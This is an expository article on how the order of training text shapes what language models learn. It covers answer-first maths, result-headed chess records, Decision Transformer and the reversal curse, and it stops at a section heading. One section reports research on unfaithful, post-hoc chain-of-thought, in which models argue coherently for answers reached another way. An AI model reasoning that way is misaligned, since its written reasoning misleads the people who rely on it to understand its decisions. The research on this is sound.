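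To test this, they further trained one 10-million-parameter model from each order on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The two models did equally well at the first task, solving difficult chess puzzles. The second task was to judge which side was ahead and by how much, by sorting positions into nine classes based on scores from Stockfish, a strong chess program. The model trained with the position first was significantly more accurate at this second task.

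The position-first model's advantage on this second task may come partly from the task's format. A model receives a position and has to predict what comes after it, which the position-first model had practised throughout training. The moves-first model had seen positions only at the end of a game's record, where nothing that followed depended on them. The puzzles came as sequences of moves, which should if anything favour the moves-first model, yet the position-first model matched it. The results therefore give some support to the idea that predicting moves from a final position teaches a model more about chess, but they don't separate this from the effect of familiar formats. Finzi and colleagues also caution that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the extra structure may be irrelevant to it.

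The chess experiment shows why a model's loss is a poor measure of what it has learned from a given order. The position-first order made the games harder to predict, yet the model trained on it did at least as well on both new tasks. In BrainBench, too, the models with higher perplexity were no worse at recognising real results.

Chess records are much more regular than prose because the moves always determine the final position exactly. Finzi and colleagues think models could probably extract more information from many documents in a different order, but this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two matched models on the same scientific papers, one with the abstract before the body and the other with the abstract after it. The papers would need some rewriting, because references to earlier text, such as "the method described above", make no sense once that text comes later.

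## What does a model have to do when the answer comes before the derivation?

A worked maths problem is easier to reorder than a scientific paper, and anyone can check which lines follow from which. A textbook could solve 17 × 24 − 58 by writing out the steps and then the answer, or it could give the answer, 350, before the steps. In the second version, a language model has to predict the answer before it has seen any steps, and then predict steps that lead to an answer it has already seen.

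The table shows what the model has to work out for each line if the author splits 24 into 20 and 4.

| Line to predict | With the steps first | With the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 350, as the opening line | (not there) | Two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, with nothing written down |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | One multiplication | One multiplication |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | One multiplication | One multiplication |
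| 340 + 68 = 408 | One addition | One addition, which could also be 350 + 58 |
| 408 − 58 = 350 | One subtraction | Copying the answer |

When the steps come first, each line needs only one small calculation because the earlier results are already in the context. If the answer comes first, almost all the difficulty is in predicting 350. A model can still get the first digit from a rough estimate, since 17 × 24 is about 400 and 400 − 58 is 342. It can get the last digit from the final digits in the problem, because 7 × 4 ends in 8 and 8 − 8 is 0. A model that used only these two shortcuts might be left with 340 and 350. If it gave each a probability of 0.5, its loss on the answer would be 0.69 nats, while a model that did the whole calculation would have almost no loss.

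Seeing the answer first makes the steps slightly easier to predict. If a book gives 350 as the answer to 17 × 24 − 58, a model that is unsure of 17 × 24 can add 58 to 350 and get 408. But if the book misprints the answer as 340, the same method gives 398, and the model may predict the false step 17 × 24 = 398, followed by 398 − 58 = 340, which matches the printed answer.

An ideal predictor wouldn't need the shortcut, because the problem already determines the answer. Seeing 350 also wouldn't help it guess which method the author used, since every correct method gives 350, including 17 × 25 − 17 − 58.

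### A fixed number of layers for each token

Transformers pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many operations a model can do in sequence before it predicts the next token. A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because the model processes the question's tokens in parallel and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for the current and earlier tokens.

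Writing down the steps gets around the limit because each written token goes back into the model's first layer. If a model has 100 layers and writes 30 tokens of working, its answer can depend on about 3,000 layers in sequence instead of 100. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

Any large model probably has enough layers to do the four operations in 17 × 24 − 58, but it may not have enough for longer calculations. In the cellular automaton experiments, transformers learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 but did no better than chance at 48 steps.

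Yudkowsky made a similar point about writing in general. People spend hours or days writing much of the text on the internet, but GPT-4 has to predict it in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". His example was a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write. Kulveit replied that people can also improvise rap battles.

The limit of 200 steps (Yudkowsky's guess at the number of layers) applies to each token, not to the whole rap. When the model predicts the eighth line, it has the first seven in its context, and they contain some results of the writer's work. The limit therefore matters most where a text gives a result before anything that led to it.

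It also depends on the architecture. *LoopRPT* (2026) describes looped language models, which apply the same layers several times before predicting a token. If $h^{(k)}$ is the model's internal state after $k$ rounds and $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far, then

$$h^{(k+1)}=f\left(h^{(k)},x_{\le t}\right)$$

With four rounds, a stack of 100 layers can do up to 400 layers of work in sequence without writing anything.

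### Thinking that authors leave out

An answer key that reads "1. C, 2. A, 3. D" leaves out all the thinking that produced it. Polished writing also leaves out much of the thinking behind it, even when it gives its reasons in order. A published proof usually omits failed attempts, and its author may skip steps that seem obvious. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed outcome of a much longer process of human thought.

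A model can better predict an answer that comes before its derivation if it can do the derivation in its layers, so training rewards it for computing steps that aren't in the preceding text. This works only when the steps fit within those layers. If a question in the answer key takes a thousand sequential steps, a model with 100 layers can lower its loss only by finding a shortcut, memorising the answer or guessing from which letters are most common.

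Developers can instead add the missing reasoning to the training data. They often have the answer but not the reasoning, so several methods have a language model infer the reasoning from the answer.

### STaR and the answer as a hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced an influential early method of this kind. It starts with a set of problems with known answers and a few examples of written reasoning, and repeats the following steps:

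1. The model tries each problem, writing its reasoning and then an answer.
2. The method keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the method supplies the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation.
4. The method deletes the hints and fine-tunes the original model (trains it further) on all the reasoning that reached the correct answer.
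5. The new model starts again at step 1.

Without the third step, the model would learn only from the problems it can already solve. In Bayesian terms, the first step samples reasoning $r$ from $p(r\mid x)$, where $x$ is the problem, and the third samples from $p(r\mid x,y)$, where $y$ is the answer. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The resulting reasoning is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that of the choices, a grocery cart makes the most sense.

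Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5% with rationalisation, 68.8% without it, and 60.0% when trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, the school maths test, rationalisation made little difference. The model scored 10.7% with it and 10.1% without, a gap of about eight questions, and the version with rationalisation also trained for ten more rounds.

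Rationalisation helped most clearly with adding long numbers. The model learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalisation it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next. With rationalisation, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

The method checks only the final answer, which is a weak test when a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found reasoning that only repeated the question, along the lines of "the answer must be something with this property, and this option has it", without explaining why.

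### Adding thoughts to ordinary text

Ruan and colleagues applied the idea to web pages, which have no separate question and answer. They split each document into passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage, given the passage and the text before it. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the passages and these "latent thoughts". They randomly put each thought either before its passage, so that the model learned to use it in predicting the text, or after, so that the model learned to infer thoughts from text.

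The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K. Each model trained on up to 8 billion tokens, counting repeats.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of maths pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of maths pages, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the smaller set, with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
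| The smaller set, with thoughts mixed in but not paired with their passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| The smaller set, with each thought paired with its passage | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Ruan and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to pairing each thought with its passage. This explanation fits the GSM8K results better than the MATH results, where the unpaired thoughts account for most of the improvement. Part of the benefit on both tests probably comes from GPT-4o-mini, which was much better at maths than the model being trained.

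They therefore also had the small model write its own thoughts, after a start on 240 million tokens with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage $X$, the model draws four candidate thoughts $Z$ and gives each a weight:

$$w=\frac{p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)}{q(Z\mid X)}$$

The numerator is high if the thought is plausible in itself and makes the passage probable. The denominator is the probability that the model proposes this thought after reading the passage, so dividing by it corrects for thoughts the model proposes too often. The method then picks one thought at random in proportion to the weights, which brings the choice closer to the true posterior.

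Suppose the passage is "350" and the problem comes before it. The thought "17 × 24 is 408" might have a prior probability of 0.02, give the passage a probability of 0.9 and make up 10% of the model's proposals. Its weight is then 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 0.18. The thought "the answer is even" might have a prior of 0.05, give the passage a probability of 0.01 and make up 5% of proposals, so its weight is 0.01. If the model draws one of each, it is 18 times as likely to keep the first.

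Training on the chosen thoughts and repeating the process improved the MATH score for three rounds, then the score levelled off. GSM8K scores from prompting alone fell over the rounds but stayed above those of models trained on raw text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the model's ability to handle ordinary language. They tested only one small model, on mostly mathematical pages.

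### Rewarding thoughts that predict the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters to reason about what comes next in a text before seeing it. The model gets the text up to some point and writes eight separate chains of thought, each ending in a guess at the continuation. A guess gets a reward of 1 if it matches the real text and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. Because this takes a lot of compute, Dong and colleagues skipped tokens that a small model could easily predict. They used 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions as training text.

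On the hardest tokens in new problems from the same collection, the trained model was correct 23.8% of the time. The original model scored 20.4% when it predicted the token directly but only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so it evidently had to learn how to reason about a next token. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 3.3-point gain over direct prediction came from reasoning, because only the trained model was trained on this collection.

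Unlike log loss, a reward of 1 or 0 gives the model no reason to report how likely the other continuations are. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards a thought $c$ by how much it raises the log-probability of the real token $x_t$, compared with a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't think first:

$$r=\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\ln \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A thought that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.92, the increase in log probability in nats. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward.

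Both of these methods use the real token only to score a thought that the model has already written. STaR's third step and the latent-thought method instead show the model what it has to explain. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) does the same. It gives a teacher model a whole chunk of training text, and the teacher inserts thoughts at suitable points without changing the original words. The teacher can therefore see the words that follow each thought when it writes the thought.

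### Reasoning that fits the answer

A model that already has the answer can write plausible steps that played no part in reaching it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls reasoning post hoc if the model constructs it to justify a predetermined answer and it doesn't reflect how the model decided.

Writing the steps first doesn't prevent this. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, each time with a coherent argument. The researchers found preliminary evidence that these models leaned towards "yes" or "no" and then argued for that answer. The rate reached 13% for one production model, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on.

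Those two reasoning models date from early 2025. The test can detect made-up reasons only when a model contradicts itself, so a model that guesses correctly both times and then invents its reasons will pass.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts a model's reasoning off after each sentence and prompts it for an answer. If the answer stops changing early, the remaining reasoning was probably post hoc. But post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model might work out 408 − 58 in its layers and then write down the same steps. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong initial beliefs were more likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when those beliefs were weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor sign of unfaithfulness.

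*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to reason post hoc by putting the correct answer in the prompt and training the model to produce reasoning for it. The training examples use the same reasoning as those for an ordinary model and differ only in that the prompt includes the answer, so the steps may still be sound.

### What happens to a model trained on such reasoning

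*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge matters. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote solutions to the same 935 maths problems under two conditions. In one it saw only the problem, and in the other it also saw the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that leads to it. Lee and colleagues kept only solutions with the correct final answer, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set without showing either copy the answers in advance.

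The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on a 500-problem version of MATH, about the same as the original model's 95.2%. The copy trained on solutions written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. On 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second scored 44.4%. Solutions written with the answer in view were usually shorter, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a copy trained on the other solutions, shortened to match, still scored 95.0%.

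Most of the drop in score came from the instruction to reach the answer. When the model saw the answer but had to derive the result first, it scored 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. About 47% of solutions written towards the answer stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of those written without it. A copy of the model trained only on these early-answer solutions scored 64.2%, but deleting the line that first stated the answer raised this to 88.8%.

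The effect ranged from 1 to 30 percentage points across eight models, and six of the eight figures come from single training runs. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

They also tried showing the answer only for problems the model had failed, as STaR does, and the score still fell by 4.0 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains Zelikman and colleagues reported. GPT-J could barely add two-digit numbers, so even flawed reasoning could help it a lot, whereas the newer models could already solve most of the problems. CommonsenseQA is also a multiple-choice test.

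Telling a model to hide an answer it has been given can make its reasoning depend more on that answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence by how much seeing the answer reduced a model's uncertainty about each token of its reasoning. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more, and models trained on that reasoning did worse. Their alternative is to have the model first write an outline of labelled steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any values, and then fill it in. A version of this method improved scores by up to 10 points over the instructions to hide the answer.

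The harm that Lee and colleagues measured arises because the model that wrote the reasoning had the answer and the model that learned from it did not. A textbook that prints the answer first avoids this mismatch, since the answer is in the context when the model predicts the steps. But it also gives the model no practice at reasoning towards an answer it doesn't have. With $Q$ for the question, $A$ for the answer and $R$ for the reasoning, the textbook trains $P(A\mid Q)$ and $P(R\mid Q,A)$, while solving a new problem by reasoning before answering requires $P(R\mid Q)$. An ideal model could calculate $P(R\mid Q)$ from the other two by averaging over possible answers. A limited model that tried this would have to start by guessing an answer, and if it guessed 340, it might well include the false step 17 × 24 = 398 to reach it.

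## Can a record headed by its result teach a model to do better than the people in it?

Tom Shlomi, who made the argument about circuits and NP oracles on the EA Forum, also proposed training a good enough predictor on chess games whose winner is named before the moves, then starting a new game with a line stating that White wins. He expected that this could produce superhuman play. The commenter titotal couldn't rule out that a future GPT would beat the best human this way, but replied that it would still be matching patterns in human games.

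Titotal added that GPT hadn't even learned to avoid illegal moves. But Carlini reports in *chess llm* that people soon discovered that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model designed to write English, could play at roughly the level of skilled humans. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because titotal expected a predictor to play like a human.

Before this exchange, researchers had already trained chess models on records that begin with the result. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained GPT-2 on 2.8 million games, each written as a line that opened with the result and sometimes the players' ratings. About 10% of the model's moves were illegal. The higher-rated player won 70.9% of the games it generated, but the ratings and the result are both in the header, so the model could match them without connecting either to the moves. Noever and colleagues didn't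 test whether a winning header made the model play better.

*A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) describes a similar model, built by Shawn Presser, that lost to an occasional chess player. To make strong moves more likely, Presser used a header that listed Black as the winner and gave both players high ratings. One reader of the blog pointed out that a model might need this because it predicts how a game will continue. If its opponent blunders, it may infer that both players are weak and play weakly itself.

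### What a winning header changes

Bayes's theorem gives the effect of the header on an ideal predictor. Let $s$ be the game so far, $a$ a possible move for White and $W$ a win for White. Then

$$p(a\mid s,W)=p(a\mid s)\,\frac{p(W\mid s,a)}{p(W\mid s)}$$

The header multiplies each move's usual probability by how much that move raises the chance of winning. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive a general version of this formula in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

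Suppose 90% of players in some position choose a natural move and then win half their games, while 10% find a better move and win 80%. A header that records a win raises the probability of the better move from 10% to only 15%, and the chance of winning from 53% to 54.5%. Small gains like this can add up over a game. Because the header favours moves that led to more wins, an ideal predictor given that header will win at least as often as the players in its data, provided its opponents play like theirs.

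But $p(W\mid s,a)$ is the chance of winning when humans play the rest of the game. If a sacrifice works only when a dozen perfect moves follow it, human players who try it will mostly lose, and the header will make the model less likely to play it. The formula therefore supports titotal's objection.

Using the header can also lower a model's training loss only slightly. A game has three possible results, so knowing the result can reduce an ideal predictor's total loss over a game by at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on average. Games in the smaller of the two collections that Noever and colleagues used averaged 73 moves, counting both players, so the reduction is at most 0.015 nats per move. The final position, which Finzi and colleagues put before the moves in their chess experiment, contains far more information about the game than the result does.

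### Predicting actions from a stated result

Researchers have tested the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions that earn a reward. Standard methods often estimate the reward each action will lead to. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed reversing this in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the model takes the reward as an input and learns to predict the action that earned it. To get a good action, the user asks for the maximum reward.

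Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, made this a task for a GPT-style model. They started from a fixed set of recorded runs, many of them poor. At each step $t$ they wrote down the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the run, followed by the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. If a run earns 0, 2 and 3 in its three steps, its returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3, so its record reads

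$$5,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ 5,\ s_2,\ a_2,\ 3,\ s_3,\ a_3$$

The first number is therefore a result the run hasn't reached yet, and the model learns to predict actions from it. To use the trained model, someone supplies a starting state and a target return. After each action, the program lowers the target by the reward just earned, and the model predicts the next action.

One of their tests was a game in which the player must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third. In the training runs, the player acted at random. The table shows how often each method succeeded. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a leading method that estimates future rewards.

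| Method | Trained on 1,000 runs | Trained on 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions (no training) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Imitating every run | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitating only the successful runs | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |

Records headed by their results can therefore teach a model to do far better than the average behaviour in them. Some of the random runs succeeded, though, so the model didn't have to do better than the best of them. Training only on the successful runs worked about as well. Another reader of Slate Star Codex had suggested this for chess, with the model learning White's moves only from games that White won.

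The failures were more useful when data was scarce. Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of a large record of Atari games and scaled the scores so that a professional gamer gets 100. On Breakout, Decision Transformer scored 268, compared with 139 for imitating every run and 29 for imitating only the top tenth. It roughly matched or beat CQL on three of the four games, but on Qbert it scored 15 and CQL scored 104.

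On another game, Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could prompt the model with a higher return than any in the data, and they take this as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate. This is the closest of their results to Shlomi's proposal, but the model scored only 2.5 on Seaquest, so it was extrapolating from very weak play.

### When the result came from luck

Suppose a player can choose a safe option that gives 5 points, or a gamble that gives 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In every recorded run that ended with 10, the player gambled. A model asked for 10 will therefore gamble every time and score 1 on average. Asking for 5 would fix this, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best average available, even though the record contains plenty of 10s.

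Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a task in which a model does badly even when asked for the right score. The safe choice scores 1, and one of two gambles can also score 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the recorded runs that scored 1 came from that gamble, so a model asked for 1 takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model's predictions about the record are already correct.

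They proved that a model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing the result would not help predict what the environment does next, given the actions so far. In the example with the safe 5, knowing that a run ended with 10 reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Paster and colleagues also tested Decision Transformer on a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The model won 57% of the time at best, compared with 70% for CQL, and using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them made no difference. It also fell short at Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to use the rightmost column, although Paster and colleagues report its average score inconsistently, as 0.8 out of 1 in their table and no more than 0.2 in their text.

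Their fix, called ESPER, groups the runs by what the player did, regardless of how chance turned out, and replaces each run's result with its group's average. In the example, every gamble would be labeled 1 and every safe choice 5, so asking for the highest label would select the safe choice. ESPER won 81% of the time at 2048 and scored 0.99 at Connect Four. It needs a fairly good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to the settings.

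A chess result depends partly on luck, because the opponent may or may not make a mistake. Suppose White can choose a quiet move that wins 20% of games and draws the rest, or a sharp move that wins 40% and loses 60%. With half a point for a draw, the quiet move scores 0.6 on average and the sharp one 0.4. If players choose each equally often, a header that records a White win raises the model's probability of playing the sharp move to two-thirds, and its average score falls from 0.50 to 0.47. A header with high ratings is less prone to this problem, because a rating reflects many games and much of the luck averages out, as it does within ESPER's groups.

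Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that conditioning on the result finds nearly the best behaviour if chance plays almost no part and the target result is common enough in the data. In one of their counterexamples, the only results are wins and losses. Suppose one action wins 90% of the time and another wins 10%, but the players in the data choose the better action only one time in ten. Each action then accounts for half of all wins. A model asked for a win picks each action half the time and wins 50% of its games, which is more than the players' 18% but far less than the 90% it would win by always choosing the better action.

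### Good choices from different runs

Even when luck plays no part, a model that learns from whole runs may be unable to combine the best parts of several. Suppose some walkers start at A and go either to B or to a dead end, and those who reach B always take a wrong turn there. Others start at C, pass through B and reach the goal. The best route from A goes through B, but no walker from A reached the goal, so the results of walks from A don't favor B over the dead end. A method that estimates the value of each place can learn that B is worth reaching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on the result can fail in this way even with unlimited data.

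A good enough run can be rare. If a perfect run takes ten independent choices and players get each one right a tenth of the time, only one run in ten billion will be perfect. On benchmark mazes that require a model to combine parts of different runs, methods based on estimated values did much better than Decision Transformer, which conditions on the result. But conditioning on the result did well on a set of just 25 human demonstrations, which were already good but left room for improvement.

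Researchers are still working on this limitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the difficulty of combining runs "the central limitation" of the approach and covers two variants designed to address it, QDT and Elastic DT. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes another method, Generalized DT, in which the model can be given a future situation in advance instead of a total reward.

A chess model that could combine one player's openings with another's endgames might outplay both. Heading a record with a win doesn't ensure this, because the header makes an opening more or less likely depending on how well the people who played it finished their games.

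### Averaging out mistakes

Chess models have outplayed everyone in their training data, but by a different mechanism. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on Lichess games between players rated below a set limit. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of around 1,500, but a third model, with a limit of 1,500, did not exceed it.

In these records the result comes after the moves, and Zhang and colleagues left out the ratings, so the models couldn't use either to choose a move. The improvement came from a low temperature setting, which makes a model pick its most probable move nearly every time instead of choosing moves in proportion to their probabilities.

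Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten blunders at random. An ideal predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.06. If it chooses moves in proportion to these probabilities, it finds the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but if it always picks the most probable move, it finds the best one every time. This works like a majority vote, because the players choose the best move more often than any one blunder.

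Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't beat the best of its experts if it has learned their exact mixture and samples from it at the normal temperature. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have produced the data for any given position. The vote also works only if the players make different mistakes. If the 60% who go wrong all make the same blunder, the model will play it every time. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group with the 1,500 limit, and they think this is why that model failed to improve on its players.

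Low temperature can also cancel the benefit of a winning header. In the earlier example, the header raised the probability of the better move from 10% to 15%. A model that always picks the most probable move still chooses the natural one, and its chance of winning drops to 50%, below the players' 53%. Someone could test Shlomi's proposal directly on Zhang and colleagues' data by moving the result to the front of each game and comparing the model's strength with winning and losing headers at several temperatures.

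Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find new solutions that a human expert couldn't. At 1,500, the models were also only about as strong as the weakest version of Stockfish they played, which was rated 1,552.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this averaging with invented facts, so the model couldn't already know the answers. They simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, and trained GPT-2 on what they wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature.

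Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model can beat every expert that don't depend on the experts' errors cancelling out. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can learn from the right expert on each subject. The model may also combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country the town is in, the model might name the country of birth. This goes further than a majority vote, because no expert in the data could have answered the question.

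## What is the reversal curse, and how firmly is it established?

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that autoregressive models trained on a fact in one order could not produce it in the other. A model that has read "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be able to say who Tereshkova was, but it will fail to name the first woman in space unless other training text put the description first.

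Berglund and colleagues define the reversal curse using a name $n$, the description $d$ that followed it in training, and a random name $n_r$. A model has the curse if, given the description, it is no more likely to produce the right name than the random one, or $P(n\mid d) \le P(n_r\mid d)$. A model that correctly answered reversed questions half as often as forward ones wouldn't meet this strict condition, though researchers also use the term loosely for gaps of that kind.

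A language model predicts what people write, so logic alone doesn't require it to assign a high probability to the reversed sentence. Berglund and colleagues argue that it should anyway, because people often vary the order in which they mention things. If "A is B" appears in a collection of texts, "B is A" is more likely to appear there than a sentence that pairs B with a random name, and a model that learns well would have picked up this pattern.

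### Ninety invented facts

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions so that they could control the order in which each fact appeared in training. A typical sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always put the name first, and 30 always put the description first. Another 30 appeared in both orders, as examples that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these sentences and then tested it with new wordings. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

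| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word.

A model could score 0% and still have learned something, since if it raised the right name's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, it would still almost never give that name. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log probabilities of the right name and a random one, in three training runs at each of four model sizes. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. In 11 of them, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, perhaps because some of the random names came from facts that put the description first.

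Each run compared only 30 pairs, so it could have missed a small effect. The p-values from two of the three runs with the largest model don't rule out a fourfold rise in the right name's probability. But the right name typically had a probability of about one in 40,000 in those runs, so even a fourfold rise would have left it very unlikely.

Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to help the models, and none worked. They included paraphrases and facts in both orders in the training data, varied the learning rate and batch size, and tested smaller versions of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-7b. A larger dataset of 40,000 sentences, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, left the reversed score at 0%. Prompt tuning, which trains a set of input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, also failed. They acknowledge that some setting they didn't try might have worked.

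### Celebrities' parents and reversed instructions

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Because the model might name a sibling, the researchers asked for the child ten times and counted one correct answer as a success.

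The researchers call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4 had read. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about individuals, which could make it avoid questions about celebrities' parents. But Llama-1 models without any such training were much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4's score of 33% is also far better than random names would achieve, presumably because it had read some of these facts in both orders, so this experiment doesn't show the reversal curse in the strict sense.

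The third experiment is closer to text that gives the answer first. Berglund and colleagues collected 1,100 questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web", and turned them into instructions. In one set, each instruction gave the question and then the answer to use. In the other, the answer came before the question. They trained Llama-1 models on one of the sets, along with worked examples for 1,000 of the pairs, and then asked the remaining 100 questions. Models trained with the question first answered over 80% correctly, compared with under 7% for models trained with the answer first. The researchers attribute the lower score to chance, since a model can sometimes be right by repeating a plausible answer from its training.

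The failure largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed such statements with at least 96.7% accuracy. Very small models may still struggle with the fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that models on the scale of GPT-2 preferred a wrong name when completing a father-son statement in reverse.

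### Influence functions and invented biographies

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few dozen facts is quite unlike ordinary training, so evidence from other methods matters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined ordinarily trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a model's log probability for a given completion would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular text.

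One prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the invented name "Zorald Pfaff" as the completion. Texts that mentioned the presidency before the name had a strong influence, even when worded differently. Texts that put the name first had much less influence, and deleting the presidency from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name rather than the fact.

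Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern in translation from English to Mandarin. The most influential texts mostly gave the English first. The researchers report that swapping the two languages reduced influence by a factor of ten or more, although in their printed example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. A text with the Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English after the Mandarin added very little. They caution that influence functions describe small changes around the final weights, and that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders in ways this method misses.

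Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name, then gave six details, including a birth date, a university and an employer. For half of the people, the training also included questions that listed such details and asked for the name, so the models were trained extensively on the task. The models scored close to zero on the other half, even when a question listed every detail and asked only for a first name. Guessing among the 400 possible first names would score 0.25%.

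Rewriting each biography five times and shuffling the sentences didn't help as long as the name stayed at the front. Accuracy improved only when some of the details came before the name, so the model had read them in the order the question used. This experiment addresses the concern that the first experiment's few dozen facts, added late in training, might behave differently from facts a model learns from the start.

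Allen-Zhu and Li also gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, because they couldn't control what GPT-4 had read. However, copies of a novel nearly always keep its sentences in the same order.

### Which statements can be reversed

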